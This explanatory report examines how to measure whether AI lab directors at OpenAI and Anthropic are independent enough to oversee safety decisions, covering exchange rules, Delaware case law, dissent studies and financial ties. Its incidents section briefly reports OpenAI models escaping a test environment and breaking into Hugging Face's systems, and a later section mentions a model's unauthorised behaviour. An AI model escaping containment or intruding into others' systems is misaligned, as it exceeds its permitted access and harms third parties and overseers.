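# Measuring whether AI lab directors are independent enough to oversee safety

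## Directors, safety decisions and the legal tests of independence

Director independence is the freedom of a company's board members from ties that might bias their judgement in favour of the people they oversee. Stock exchanges and courts test for it when they decide who may sit on certain committees, or who may approve a deal in which the chief executive has a stake. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, directors may also have to make safety decisions, such as whether to hold back a model that management wants to sell. The legal tests are the usual starting point for judging whether directors would make such a decision against the chief executive's wishes.

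A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and supervises the managers who run the business day to day. Some directors are also managers. The others, called non-executives, usually have careers elsewhere and meet a few times a year. An independent director is a non-executive whom the board or a rule classes as free of material ties to the company, meaning ties large enough to influence that person's judgement. Boards delegate detailed work, such as checking the accounts or setting executives' pay, to small committees of directors.

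Directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of people who control what belongs to others. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, these are a duty of care (to inform oneself and deliberate properly) and a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interests before one's own). In an ordinary company, directors owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, which is also a PBC. The foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit,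 its mission and the public.

### Which safety decisions reach the board

A director's independence can matter only for decisions that come before the board, and at Anthropic an ordinary release does not have to go to the board. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the procedure under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The chief executive and a manager called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors, must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that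 other companies' AI already poses. A safety and risk committee of the board also helps oversee model safety.

OpenAI gives directors a more direct role in releases through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board. The SSC reviews model safety and can require the company to halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. The testimony appears in a progress review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring.

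Changes to a lab's safety policy deserve as much of a board's attention as any single release, because they set the standard for all later releases. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. It called for the company to update the framework before any model reached "critical", the highest capability level, for which it contained no worked-out safeguards. Not For Private Gain found that by early September 2026 OpenAI had placed its Astra model at that level for cyber operations without making the update, though the company had announced in August that one would follow.

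Incidents are harder to oversee because somebody has to tell the directors about them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's investigation. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about earlier failures of the same kind, which OpenAI staff had noticed from May onwards.

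### The stock exchange tests

The two main American exchanges, Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. These rules now apply to Anthropic, whose shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but not to OpenAI, which remains private. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who could say no when the company's commercial and safety interests conflict.

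Each exchange has bright lines, fixed criteria that prevent a director from counting as independent, whatever the board thinks of that person's character. Most of these criteria cover the previous three years.

| Tie | Nasdaq | NYSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | Employee of the company now or within three years | Same |
| Family | Family member was an executive officer within three years | Same |
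| Payments to the director or family | More than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the past three years, apart from fees for board service | Same |
| Business between the company and the director's firm | Director is an executive, partner or controlling shareholder of a firm, and payments in either direction exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more | Director works for a firm, and payments in either direction exceed 2% of that firm's revenue or $1 million, whichever is more |
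| Pay-setting | Director is an executive of a firm whose pay committee includes one of the company's executives | Same |
| Audit | Director is a partner of the company's auditor, or worked on its audit within three years | Similar, and also covers the auditor's current employees |

Nasdaq defines family broadly. According to the law-firm guide Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), the definition includes spouses, parents, children, siblings, in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, other than domestic staff. It does not include friends, mentors or former business partners.

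The business thresholds are generous when the companies are large. Suppose an AI lab with revenue of $30 billion sells services worth $100 million a year to a company with revenue of $10 billion, and the customer's chief executive joins the lab's board. The Nasdaq limit is 5% of the lab's revenue, or $1.5 billion, and the NYSE limit is 2% of the customer's revenue, or $200 million. The director passes both tests, although the contract may matter a good deal to the customer's business.

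LawCast's *Nasdaq Board Independence Standards* (2019) notes that stock ownership is not on Nasdaq's list of disqualifying relationships and does not by itself rule out a director's independence. The NYSE takes the same view, even of a large holding, because its concern is independence from management.

A director who passes the bright-line tests still counts as independent only after the board has reviewed the director's other relationships and found that none is material. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's handbook, boards of Nasdaq companies make this determination every year and name their independent directors in the annual proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote. A director who passes both steps is formally independent. Bank supervisors separately assess independence of mind, the ability to form one's own judgement and act on it under pressure.

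Some listed companies don't need an independent majority. Under the NYSE manual, a company is "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the votes for electing directors. A controlled company is exempt from several requirements, including those for an independent majority and for independent pay and nominating committees, but it must still have an independent audit committee. Nasdaq has a similar exemption, and Anthropic told investors that it counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company they own, while the LTBT elects the board's majority. The exemption is optional, so an assessor should check the proxy statement to see whether the company uses it. Newly listed companies also have a year to reach an independent majority.

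### Delaware's case-by-case inquiry

Delaware's courts have traditionally judged a director's independence by whether that director could decide a particular matter impartially, given their ties to the people with something at stake. The courts do not restrict themselves to a fixed list of ties.

The most useful example for safety is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder then sued managers and directors on the company's behalf. Delaware normally lets the board decide whether to bring such a suit, so the shareholder had to give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of the directors could decide fairly. The lower court found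 such reasons for seven of the fifteen directors, one short of a majority.

The eighth director whose independence was in dispute was W.J. Rankin, Blue Bell's retired chief financial officer. He had reason to be grateful to the family of the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Rankin had started as an assistant to Kruse's father and risen to lead the finance department, and the family had later led a fundraising effort that resulted in a local college naming a building after him. The lower court had given weight to Rankin's vote against Kruse on whether one person should be both chief executive and chair. The Supreme Court gave that vote little weight, reasoning that deciding to sue someone is a much graver step than voting against him on a governance question. It concluded that there was reason to doubt Rankin's independence from Kruse.

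The court was ruling only on the complaint, so it took the shareholder's allegations as true and made no finding that Rankin had actually favoured Kruse. Its reasoning still applies well to AI labs. A director can owe their career to a chief executive without failing any exchange's bright-line test, since former employment stops counting after three years. A vote against the chief executive on a small matter is also weak evidence that the director would be independent on a large one.

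The court also revived the claim that Blue Bell's directors had failed to oversee food safety. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no procedure requiring managers to report on the subject and no regular time set aside to discuss it, while managers were receiving bad inspection results. Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and the court held that directors must at least try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring such a risk. Model safety is arguably as central to an AI lab, but Blue Bell was subject to detailed health regulations, and Delaware's oversight cases have mostly concerned breaches of law. A shareholder would find it harder to win if a lab released a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

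### The 2025 presumption

In March 2025 Delaware gave the exchange tests more weight in court by passing Senate Bill 21, which amended the conflict-of-interest provisions of its corporation law. If a listed company's board has determined that a director is independent under the exchange's rules, courts now presume that the director is disinterested in a disputed transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger can rebut this presumption only with substantial and specific facts about a material interest or relationship. At a listed company, an inquiry like the one into Rankin would therefore start with a presumption in the director's favor.

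The bill also created safe harbours, procedures that protect a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder from claims for breach of fiduciary duty. One is approval by a committee of directors whom the board has found to be disinterested. If a judge later finds that one member was not disinterested, the approval can still stand as long as a majority of the disinterested members voted for it.

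Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, soon challenged SB 21. Clearway had bought a wind-power asset from its majority shareholder for $117 million, up from an initial price of $107 million, and Rutledge alleged that it had overpaid. A committee had approved the purchase, but the public shareholders had no separate vote. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) recorded as undisputed that Clearway's board had found the committee's members independent under NYSE standards. Rutledge argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally stripped the court, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, of its power to grant relief, and that the law could not eliminate claims over deals that predated it.

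The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* on 27 February 2026. It held that the legislature had changed the standard courts use to review such deals without taking the cases away from them, and that the legislature could apply the new standard to past transactions. The court did not have to decide whether Clearway's committee was in fact independent.

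SB 21 may seldom come up in disputes about safety, because it deals with conflicted transactions and the release of a model is not normally one. Its presumption of independence also protects only directors of listed companies, so it does not currently cover OpenAI's directors. The law still affects assessors indirectly. Suits against formally independent directors are now harder to win, so the absence of a successful suit is weaker evidence that a director has no compromising ties.

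### How OpenAI's board certifies its own members

OpenAI's independence requirement comes from an agreement with California. In October 2025 the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the state's attorney general agreed not to object, based on a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, and allows only independent directors on the committees for audit and risk, for pay and for nominations. An independent director may not be an employee or a manager. The director must also have no relationship or interest that could compromise his or her judgement, "in the determination of the PBC Board", which means the board decides which of its own members qualify.

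Boards of listed companies also certify their own members, but they must apply the exchanges' bright-line tests and publish the result. OpenAI's clause is stricter than the exchange rules in one way, because "relationship or interest" is wide enough to cover a director's shares or ties to an investor. But it contains no figures, look-back period or duty to publish. As of early September 2026, OpenAI had not said which directors it regards as independent or what standard it applies. Not For Private Gain points out that Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only manager on the board, so OpenAI meets the requirement on a narrow reading. The coalition doubts that OpenAI meets it on a broader reading, because it believes most directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the sector that could affect their judgement.

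The Foundation could correct a lenient finding, since its board appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, but the two boards have almost the same members. The agreement bars the SSC's chair from the PBC's board and required at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the reorganisation. OpenAI had not named that second director by early September 2026.

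### Independence from managers and independence from investors

The exchange rules took their present form after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In a filing with the SEC, the American securities regulator, the NYSE described its proposed standards as "aimed at helping to restore investor confidence". They addressed the danger that managers would enrich themselves or hide bad results at shareholders' expense. Leaving shareholdings out of the independence test makes sense for that purpose, because a director with a large stake loses money when managers waste company funds and so has a reason to watch them.

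A safety decision can instead put managers and shareholders on the same side. Sharma imagines a launch for which the company has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release and the finance chief expects a delay to reduce the quarter's revenue. A delay would hurt managers with targets to meet and, at least in the short run, shareholders, while much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. A large shareholding, which made a director a good guard against waste, is now a reason to side with management. A director asked to approve the delay may therefore need independence from both managers and shareholders, but the exchange tests examine only independence from management.

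Shareholders also suffer when a company's product does harm, as Blue Bell's did, and a shareholder sued that company's directors. On many safety questions, then, a director who thinks only of the share price will reach the right answer. But the interests of shareholders and the public differ when the harm is uncertain or distant, or when it falls mostly on outsiders. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much damage the public suffers.

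OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows that a board can face pressure from several groups at once. Directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, recount that within a day investors and employees were reported to be pressing for his return, and that nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. He returned within the week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Because the board cited candour rather than the safety of a particular model, the episode is an imperfect guide to how a dispute over a release would go. But directors who were independent only of the chief executive would have had no protection from most of this pressure.

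Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms that back a start-up usually insist on a board seat and use it to influence budgets, strategy and the choice of senior managers. Before Anthropic went public, holders of its preferred shares elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A director elected this way can be entirely independent of management and still owe the seat to investors who stand to lose from a delay.

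A director's dependence on a manager can also favour caution. If a chief executive is more worried about a model than the investors are, a loyal director will vote for a delay. The outcome may be good, but the vote isn't evidence that the director would object if the chief executive changed course.

Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the PBC's directors must consider only the company's mission on safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests. Given that duty, the independence clause should be read to exclude anyone whose wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's value, because that interest could compromise their judgement on these questions. No public information shows whether the board reads the clause this way.

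At Anthropic, the LTBT's trustees face a stricter standard of independence than the directors they elect. Anthropic says the trustees are independent of its management and investors, hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time. The directors come under Nasdaq's rules, which don't limit how much of the company they can own.

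## Deciding what counts as challenge, and what a count of independent directors predicts

The exchange and court tests describe a director's ties. To learn whether those ties predict anything, researchers have to observe directors resisting management, which is difficult because boards meet in private. Challenge is anything a director does to test or resist management, such as pressing a question, demanding information, setting a condition or delaying a decision. The most formal kind is dissent, which means a recorded vote against a proposal or a recorded abstention.

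Researchers have mostly studied votes, board minutes, dismissals of chief executives and resignations of directors. At an AI lab, an assessor can also look at delays to model releases and at conditions that directors attach to releases. Each measure misses a good deal, and the choice of measure affects whether a board looks compliant or demanding.

### Votes against management in China

American companies don't publish how their directors vote, but Chinese listed companies have had to since 2004. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Regulatory Penalties* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes two overlapping rules from December 2004. The Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges began to require companies to disclose the votes for and against each proposal and the names and reasons of any dissenting directors, but only for meetings that deal with material business decisions. The securities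 regulator closed part of this gap by requiring companies to list every dissent by an independent director in their annual reports.

Ding and colleagues searched 39,355 annual reports and the disclosures from 263,276 board meetings, covering 3,728 companies between 2004 and 2019. At least one independent director dissented on 2,394 (0.27%) of the 878,193 proposals those boards considered.

At that rate, a typical board would go more than a decade between dissents. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, by Jiang, Wan and Zhao, cites a 2004 survey of 204 companies by the Shanghai exchange's research centre, which found that the average board met 7.4 times a year and reviewed 3.6 proposals at each meeting, or about 27 proposals a year. A dissent rate of 0.27% would then produce 0.073 dissents a year, or one in about 14 years. The counts in Ding and colleagues imply slightly fewer proposals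 per company and a gap of about 16 years. Both gaps are far longer than the six consecutive years that a Chinese independent director may serve at one company.

Most boards never recorded a dissent, and a small number recorded several. In any given year, only 2.65% of companies had a dissent, so the average company would have a year with at least one dissent about once in 38 years. Over the whole period, 14.5% of companies had at least one. If the 2,394 dissents had been spread at random across the proposals, well over a third of companies would have had one.

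Some of those few boards may have had unusually independent directors, but many were probably voting on especially bad proposals. Jiang and colleagues found that dissent was more common at companies that were owed large sums by related parties, a sign that insiders may be taking money out of the business. Investments, mergers and restructurings accounted for 30% of the proposals that drew dissent, deals with related parties for 16%, and accounting and disclosure for 14%. In most of these disputes, an independent director was protecting outside shareholders against insiders. A director who delays a model for the public's sake may be acting against the interests of both groups, and the Chinese votes provide little evidence about that kind of dissent.

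Recorded votes also leave out much of the resistance that occurs. A Chinese director can consent, object, abstain or express a reservation, but companies report each reservation as either a consent or an objection. More importantly, managers can avoid a dissent by not proposing anything the directors would reject. In the 2004 survey, company chairmen put 88% of proposals on the agenda, and management or large shareholders sponsored the rest. A chairman who knows that the directors are demanding will bring them better proposals or settle their objections before the meeting, so a strong board can have as few recorded dissents as a passive one.

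Directors can dissent for reasons other than independence. Chinese company law holds directors responsible for the consequences of a proposal unless there is explicit evidence that they dissented, so they can vote against it to protect themselves. Ding and colleagues estimate that directors became about twice as likely to dissent after regulators penalised someone they knew from another board. An AI lab's directors face no comparable rule on model releases, so they have one less reason to put an objection on record.

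Dissent by independent directors in China seldom stopped a proposal. On 597 of the 859 disputed proposals that Jiang and colleagues collected for 2004 to 2012, only one independent director dissented. The votes mattered mainly because outsiders could see them. Share prices fell by an average of 2.6% around the disclosure of a dissent, press coverage rose to more than four times its normal level, and banks reduced lending to the company. A director who loses a vote at OpenAI or Anthropic cannot expect these effects, because neither company has to publish the vote. An assessor with access to the records should still look for lone dissents, since they give information about individual directors that is missing from the board's final decision.

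### What the minutes add

Board minutes can record challenge that never leads to a vote. For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach obtained detailed minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. They coded each issue that the boards and their committees discussed by what the directors did about it.

The directors disagreed with the chief executive on about 2.5% of issues. They asked for more information or an update on 8%, and took an initiative on 8.1%. They did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings, but a researcher who counted only disagreements would have called these boards passive.

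The rate of disagreement in the Israeli minutes is about nine times the rate of dissent in the Chinese filings. Part of the difference must come from the countries and companies studied. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a more consensus-driven culture may help explain why dissent is rare in China, though they note that disagreement was uncommon in Israel too. The two measures also cover different behaviour, since a director can argue with a chief executive and then vote for the proposal.

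Requests for information are the hardest items in the minutes to interpret. A director who asks for another test of a dangerous capability, and withholds approval until the results arrive, has exercised real power, but the same request may be only a formality if management ships the model anyway. An assessor should therefore check whether each request was answered before the decision and whether the answer changed anything. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that management presented only one option on 99% of issues. A board that regularly asks to see alternatives, such as a limited release or a later date, is unusual even if it then accepts management's preference.

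Minutes are imperfect evidence because the company writes them, often with a lawyer's help and with future lawsuits in mind, and a heated argument may appear as "discussion followed". Eleven companies with a government shareholder are also a narrow basis for estimating a general rate. For outsiders, getting access to minutes is the larger obstacle. Delaware allows shareholders with a proper purpose to inspect board minutes, which is how the shareholder in the Blue Bell case learned how little the directors had discussed food safety. Without that right or an invitation from the lab, an assessor will have to rely on public events.

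### Dismissals and resignations

Dismissal is the most visible action a board can take against a chief executive. Researchers like to use it as a measure because departures are public and can be compared across thousands of companies. Companies tend to announce a firing as a retirement or a mutual decision, so researchers usually have to infer which departures were forced from press reports and the executive's age. They then test whether dismissal is more likely after poor results, assuming that a vigilant board removes a failing chief executive.

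Economists judge whether a chief executive is failing by profits or share returns, so one who releases a dangerous model early may do well on both and not count as failing. Dismissal is also too drastic to measure everyday oversight. A board might stop several releases without wanting a new chief executive, or dismiss one for reasons unrelated to any release.

OpenAI's directors showed that they were willing to take an extreme step when they dismissed Sam Altman over his candour in 2023. His candour came up again in 2026, when a jury heard a suit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that testimony repeatedly concerned both men's management styles and trustworthiness. A dismissal over trust is only indirect evidence about a decision to delay, though trust in a chief executive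 does bear on safety because directors rely on management for most of what they know.

Resignations are easier to find but harder to interpret, because a director may leave in protest, under pressure or because of other commitments, and the public announcement is often worded the same way in each case. An American listed company must tell the SEC if a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and must file any letter the director has written about it. That rule now covers Anthropic, but not OpenAI while it remains private.

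After Altman was reinstated, two independent directors who had voted to remove him resigned, and others took their seats. An assessor who simply counted resignations would treat these as evidence of challenge, and in a sense they were, but the two directors could no longer object to anything at OpenAI. One of the directors who had voted for the dismissal gave evidence at the Musk trial, and the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that the testimony suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. An assessor should record who resigned and why as evidence about those people, and rate the current board on what its current members have done.

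### Delays and conditions on releases

Delays come closest to the decision an assessor cares about, but they are easy to credit to the wrong people. OpenAI announced two delays in late summer 2026, and both times the public explanation centred on the company's own staff.

In August OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model after internal evaluations, saying it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It planned more testing and tighter security before any release, and said its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The delay is evidence that management followed a written rule, but it does not show whether the directors insisted on the delay or merely heard about it.

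On 28 September OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also described the delay as the company's choice. OpenAI announced it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models, so the delay may also have helped the company politically.

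These delays may well have made the models safer, but they are poor evidence about the independence of OpenAI's directors, because the board has nothing to resist when the chief executive has already decided to wait. A delay counts as challenge only if management wanted to go ahead, or preferred an earlier date, and a director or committee caused the change. The same applies to conditions. A requirement for extra monitoring counts for more if the company lost time, customers or computing capacity because of it than if management had already planned to add it.

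The assessor therefore needs to know management's position before the directors intervened. The best evidence would be the risk assessment and recommended release date that management sent to the board, compared with the final decision. This comparison would also capture quiet influence, such as a committee chair persuading the chief executive by telephone, as long as someone had written down the original plan. It would miss plans that managers dropped because they expected the directors to object.

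### How little silence proves

Most boards will have few or no recorded objections, so an assessor has to decide how much to conclude from that. A likelihood ratio helps by comparing how probable the same record would be if the board were willing to object with how probable it would be if it were not.

Suppose a willing board objects to 5% of the safety decisions it sees, and an unwilling board to 0.3%. These rates are illustrative. The 5% is a guess, the 0.3% is close to the Chinese rate of dissent, and nobody has measured either at an AI lab. At these rates, a willing board has about a 36% chance of making 20 decisions without objecting (0.95^20), and an unwilling board about a 94% chance (0.997^20). Twenty decisions without an objection are therefore about 2.6 times as likely from an unwilling board as from a willing one.

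That is weak evidence. An assessor who first thought the two explanations equally likely would now put the chance that the board is unwilling at 72%. The assessor would need to see 48 decisions without an objection to reach odds of 10 to 1.

The result depends heavily on how often a willing board would have had good reason to object. The table varies that rate and keeps the unwilling board's rate at 0.3%.

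| How often a willing board objects | Odds favouring "unwilling" after 5 silent decisions | After 20 silent decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5% | 1.3 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 20% | 3 to 1 | 82 to 1 |

A board's silence on routine decisions shows almost nothing about its willingness to object, because there is little to object to, but a long silence across many difficult decisions is strong evidence that it is unwilling. An assessor will therefore learn more from a few decisions in which safety staff disagreed with management or a test result was close to a limit than from a long list of minor updates. At Anthropic the list of decisions will be short in any case, because ordinary releases don't have to go to the board.

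An objection is much stronger evidence than a silence. With the original rates of 5% and 0.3%, a single objection among 20 decisions would favour "willing" by about 6.7 to 1. These calculations treat every decision as a separate test, but 20 updates to one family of models may raise the same question 20 times, and the clustering in China suggests that objections come in groups. The real odds would then be closer to even than the calculated ones.

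### What Zico Kolter's testimony can show

The most direct public evidence of board-level challenge at an AI lab is Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that its questions had caused delays "many other times". Kolter also said that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

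The testimony shows that the committee has affected at least one release. It also fits the Israeli minutes, in which directors asked for information more often than they disagreed. Someone who counted only formal requests would have missed most of the delays Kolter described. Kolter was speaking in court, where a false statement would have carried legal risk, and the claims were specific enough to check against OpenAI's records.

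Kolter was not a neutral observer, however. Kolter chairs the safety committee, and evidence that it was active helped the defence against Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Kolter's account could be accurate and still make an ordinary exchange of questions sound like firmer oversight than it was. The phrase "sort of formally" leaves some doubt about what the committee did on the two occasions.

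The number of reviews is missing too. Two requests for delay would be a high rate of challenge in ten reviews but a modest one in a hundred. If there had been 20 reviews, the illustrative rates above would favour "willing" by more than 100 to 1. That figure would be badly misleading, because it assumes an unwilling committee would hardly ever ask for a delay. Even a deferential committee might ask if it knew management was happy to wait.

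The absence of pushback could therefore mean that management accepted the committee's authority even when a delay hurt the company, which would be an excellent sign. It could also mean that the delays were short, convenient or already likely, in which case the committee hasn't yet imposed one that management had strong reason to resist. Not For Private Gain welcomes the evidence that the SSC has used its powers but points out that the public doesn't know when or why it did so.

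OpenAI could settle much of this by disclosing, for each formal request, the planned release date, the reason for the delay, its length and what changed before the model came out. It could also disclose the total number of reviews, which would show what share led to a formal request. Until then, the testimony supports the moderate conclusion that the committee asks questions that sometimes slow releases, but its willingness to hold out against a determined chief executive is untested in public. The testimony also describes the committee only as a whole, so it doesn't show how individual members behaved.

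### Why boards and outcomes are hard to separate

Direct evidence of challenge is scarce, so assessors often use the share of a board's directors who are independent. This share is easy to calculate, and investors already use it. The obvious test of the measure is whether companies with more independent directors do better. But companies choose their own boards, so a link between board independence and results may have another cause, a problem known as endogeneity.

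The bias can run in either direction. A company in trouble may appoint independent directors to reassure investors, and independence will appear alongside poor results that it did not cause. Independence will look more beneficial than it is if well-run companies appoint such directors because their managers already welcome scrutiny. At an AI lab, a cautious founder might recruit independent directors and also release models slowly, which would make the directors look effective even if they had never changed a decision.

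Endogeneity can also hide a real effect. Jiang and colleagues explain that well-governed companies tend to appoint diligent directors and to make fewer proposals that would harm outside shareholders. These directors then have little to vote against, so a researcher comparing companies would wrongly conclude that diligence doesn't affect dissent.

They solved this by comparing directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences in the company, the board, the date or the quality of the proposal could not explain why one director dissented and another approved. This allowed them to study how career incentives affect votes, but it limited the main analysis to 721 proposals on which the independent directors split. The method cannot explain why most boards never split. An assessor who had a lab's voting records could use it, because when directors receive the same risk report and vote differently,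 the difference reflects something about the directors.

### The share of independent directors and company performance

*The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) is one of the best-known tests of board composition. It compares the boards that more than 900 large American companies had in 1991 with several measures of the companies' performance in the years before and after. The long period mattered because a better board might take years to improve a company's results.

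They measured independence as the percentage of directors who were independent minus the percentage who were insiders. An eleven-member board with eight independent directors, two managers and one outsider who has business ties to the company would score 73% minus 18%, or 55 percentage points. If a third manager replaced that outsider, the score would fall to 45, even though the board would still have eight independent directors.

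Bhagat and Black found that companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent afterwards. They found no evidence that this helped, and companies with more independent boards did not perform better than others. The first finding is an example of endogeneity, because poor performance was affecting the board. The long time span helped Bhagat and Black see the order of events, but this was still not an experiment, because companies had chosen their own boards for reasons that the two could only partly observe.

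Results from other countries differ. Jiang and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2015), who studied a large sample of Chinese listed companies and found that independent directors improved performance and reduced how much insiders diverted from the business. Independent directors may have more to prevent where controlling shareholders commonly take money out of companies. If so, their value depends on the problem they need to prevent, and neither study concerns a problem much like the release of a dangerous model.

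Company performance is also an indirect measure of challenge. A board could block a reckless project every year with little visible effect on the accounts, because nobody can observe the losses it avoided. At a lab, a justified delay might reduce revenue. The lack of a correlation between independent directors and profits is a reason to doubt that adding such directors makes companies more successful, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they object.

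### A forced change in board membership

In *Board Structure and Monitoring* (2015), Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis came closer to measuring how independence affects directors' behaviour. They used the 2003 introduction of NYSE and Nasdaq rules that required boards to have a majority of independent directors. The rules also gave independent directors control over nominations, which at NYSE companies meant a nominating committee made up entirely of them. Some companies already complied, but others had to change their boards. Because the rules forced these changes, they were much less likely to reflect the companies' own circumstances.

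Guo and Masulis studied how strongly a chief executive's chance of being forced out depended on the company's performance, and whether that link grew stronger at the companies the rules had compelled to change. They used the companies that already complied as a comparison group because both groups had faced the same accounting scandals, new laws and market conditions.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the share of chief executives dismissed after a bad year rose from 4% before the rules to 8% afterwards at non-compliant companies, and from 5% to 6% at compliant ones. The compliant companies' rise of one percentage point estimates what would have happened anyway, so the rules would account for the other three points of the non-compliant companies' four-point rise. Guo and Masulis also took good years into account, so a general rise in dismissals could not by itself produce the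 result.

They found that dismissals became significantly more sensitive to poor performance at companies that had to increase board independence than at those that already complied. The same happened at companies that had to adopt a fully independent nominating committee. Adopting one had this effect even where most of the board was already independent, and the effect was stronger where the chief executive had previously sat on the committee.

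This is better evidence than a simple correlation, though companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Before 2003 the non-compliant companies had chosen to have fewer independent directors, and they may have reacted differently to the scandals for reasons unrelated to the new rules. The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the rules. The finding also concerns companies that had to move towards an independent majority, so it doesn't show that raising the share from 70% to 90% would have a similar effect.

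Guo and Masulis's findings are compatible with Bhagat and Black's. Independent directors may dismiss failing chief executives more readily without making the average company more profitable, since dismissals are rare and a successor may do no better. Directors' effectiveness also depends on how easily they can get information. The study of dismissals is more relevant to an assessor because it measures an action directors take against a chief executive's wishes.

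This evidence applies only partly to safety. Directors who remove a chief executive after poor results usually have shareholders' approval and can cite the company's accounts. Directors who delay a profitable model may have only a disputed forecast of harm to cite. They may also need independence from shareholders, which the stock exchanges' tests don't cover.

An independent majority is a reasonable minimum for an AI lab's board, and its absence would be a warning sign. Beyond that minimum, the number of independent directors is a poor guide to how strong a board is. Two boards with the same number could respond very differently to a request for delay if the directors of one stood to lose far more money from the delay.

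## Checking financial ties

A director who would lose money from a safety delay has a reason to vote against it, even if that director passes every stock exchange test of independence. To check for this, an assessor lists everything that ties the director's income or wealth to the lab, then judges whether those ties are large enough to matter to that director.

### Listing a director's interests

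The list of financial ties should cover much more than payments from the lab. A director may own part of a supplier, run a company that buys the lab's products, or work for a fund that invested in the lab.

| Interest | What to record | What a listed American company discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares and options | Number, price paid, grant date, limits on selling | Each director's holding, and later trades |
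| Fees | Annual and meeting fees, and the part paid in shares | Each director's pay for the year |
| Outside investments | Stakes in suppliers, customers and rivals | Little, unless the company does business with the lab |
| Employer's contracts | What the employer buys or sells, and how easily it could switch | Deals above $120,000 in which the director has a material interest |
| Role at an investor | The fund's stake and the director's share of its profits | The fund's stake if it exceeds 5%, but not the director's share |

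Anthropic now has to make these disclosures. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the contracts that the company filed before its initial public offering. They include its directors' pay arrangements and the agreement that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI is private and publishes much less. The OpenAI Foundation's annual tax return must give its directors' names and pay, but it doesn't list their investments.

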